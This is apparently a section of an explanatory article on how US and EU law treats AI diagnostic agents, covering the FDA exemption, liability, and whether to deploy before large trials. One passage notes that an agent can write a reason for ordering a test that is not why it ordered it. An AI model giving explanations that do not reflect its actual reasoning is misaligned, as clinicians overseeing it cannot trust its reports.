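In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device unless it is exempt. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals, not patients, and must not analyse medical images or signals such as ECGs. It must also let professionals review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

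An agent that reads a written record and suggests tests to a doctor, with reasons, might qualify for the exemption, but one that interviews patients, interprets their scans or places orders by itself probably won't. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance for software that recommends a single option when only one is clinically appropriate. Urgent decisions remain a poor fit for the exemption because a doctor may not have time to review the basis for the advice.

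That last condition is hard to apply to language models. An agent can always write a reason for ordering a test, but that may not be why it ordered the test. Brodeur and colleagues doubt that showing doctors AMIE's reasoning would improve their diagnoses, because AMIE's confidence was so weakly related to whether it was right.

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that can diagnose diabetic eye damage without a doctor by examining photographs of the eye. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where it detected about 87% of those with the condition and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it. But IDx-DR checks for one condition using one kind of image. A diagnostic agent can name thousands of diseases, and a trial of 900 patients could not measure its accuracy for each of them.

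Frequent model changes are another difficulty. The FDA lets makers of AI devices submit a plan for future updates and then make the changes it covers without a new application each time. But a swap of the underlying language model would be hard to describe in advance, because it could change every part of an agent's behaviour.

European law has no equivalent exemption for decision support. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs approval from an independent body before sale. The requirements are strictest if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, as a missed clot could.

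The EU's AI Act classes such devices as high-risk and adds duties for them. Developers must build in automatic logs and a way for the people overseeing the system to stop it. Under the Act, those people also need to be aware of automation bias. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them until August 2028.

Both systems depend heavily on what the maker intends the software to do. A doctor who pastes a patient's notes into a general chatbot may be using a product that no regulator has assessed for diagnosis.

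### Who is liable for a mistake?

If an American doctor approved an agent's plan and the breathless woman's clot went untreated, she or her family would normally sue the doctor and the hospital. The court would ask whether a reasonably careful doctor would have done the same. Following the agent's advice would not by itself be a defence. The hospital could also be at fault if it chose a poorly tested system or gave its doctors too little time to check the orders.

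A claim against the developer is less certain to succeed, because American courts have disagreed about when software counts as a product under liability law, and the developer could argue that the doctor made the final decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in the doctor's position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. If sign-off is a formality, it shifts liability to the doctor without making the patient safer.

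A developer can accept more of the risk. The maker of IDx-DR carries malpractice insurance for its device, which makes sense because no doctor checks the diagnosis. A hospital buying a diagnostic agent could ask for similar terms, at least for the orders the agent places without a signature.

In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers products sold from December 9, 2026 and explicitly includes software. An injured patient still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can presume either point when the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI, so each country's law still governs claims against doctors.

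### Use it now or wait for trials?

Supporters of using these agents now, under supervision, compare them with the care patients currently get. Brodeur and colleagues point to a worsening shortage of primary care doctors, and Begeek also presents the shortage as the real issue behind Microsoft's system. A three-week wait for an appointment can harm a patient. Having an agent take a history before the appointment is also fairly low-risk, because a clinician sees the patient afterwards and can repeat the questions.

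The AMIE study began in April 2025 with a Gemini 2.5 model and appeared in March 2026. By the time a large trial reports, hospitals may be able to buy a much better model than the one it tested. If they wait for conclusive evidence about each version, they could wait indefinitely.

One argument for waiting is that a newer model isn't necessarily safer within the same workflow, since the risk also depends on what doctors do with its advice. Simulations have already missed some differences. Real patients rated AMIE's conversations lower than actors had in earlier studies, and fewer than half judged it honest and trustworthy. Unlike a chatbot that only takes a history, an agent that orders tests can also harm patients through radiation, biopsies and false alarms. Once a hospital has reorganised its staff around an agent, it may be reluctant to run a trial that could show the agent doesn't help.

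The trials would have to be large. Suppose doctors miss a serious disease in 5% of patients, and an agent could reduce that to 4%. If *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two rates, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

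patients in each group, or roughly 6,700. The AMIE study took about eight months to complete 100 chats at one clinic, so a trial of this size would need many clinics.

A group of hospitals could combine the two positions by introducing the agent one department at a time, in random order, and comparing departments that have it with those still waiting. Patients would start to get any benefit early, and researchers would get the comparison group that the AMIE study lacked. In the meantime, the hospitals could still require a doctor to sign every order for a scan or invasive test, and plant errors in some orders to test whether doctors catch them.
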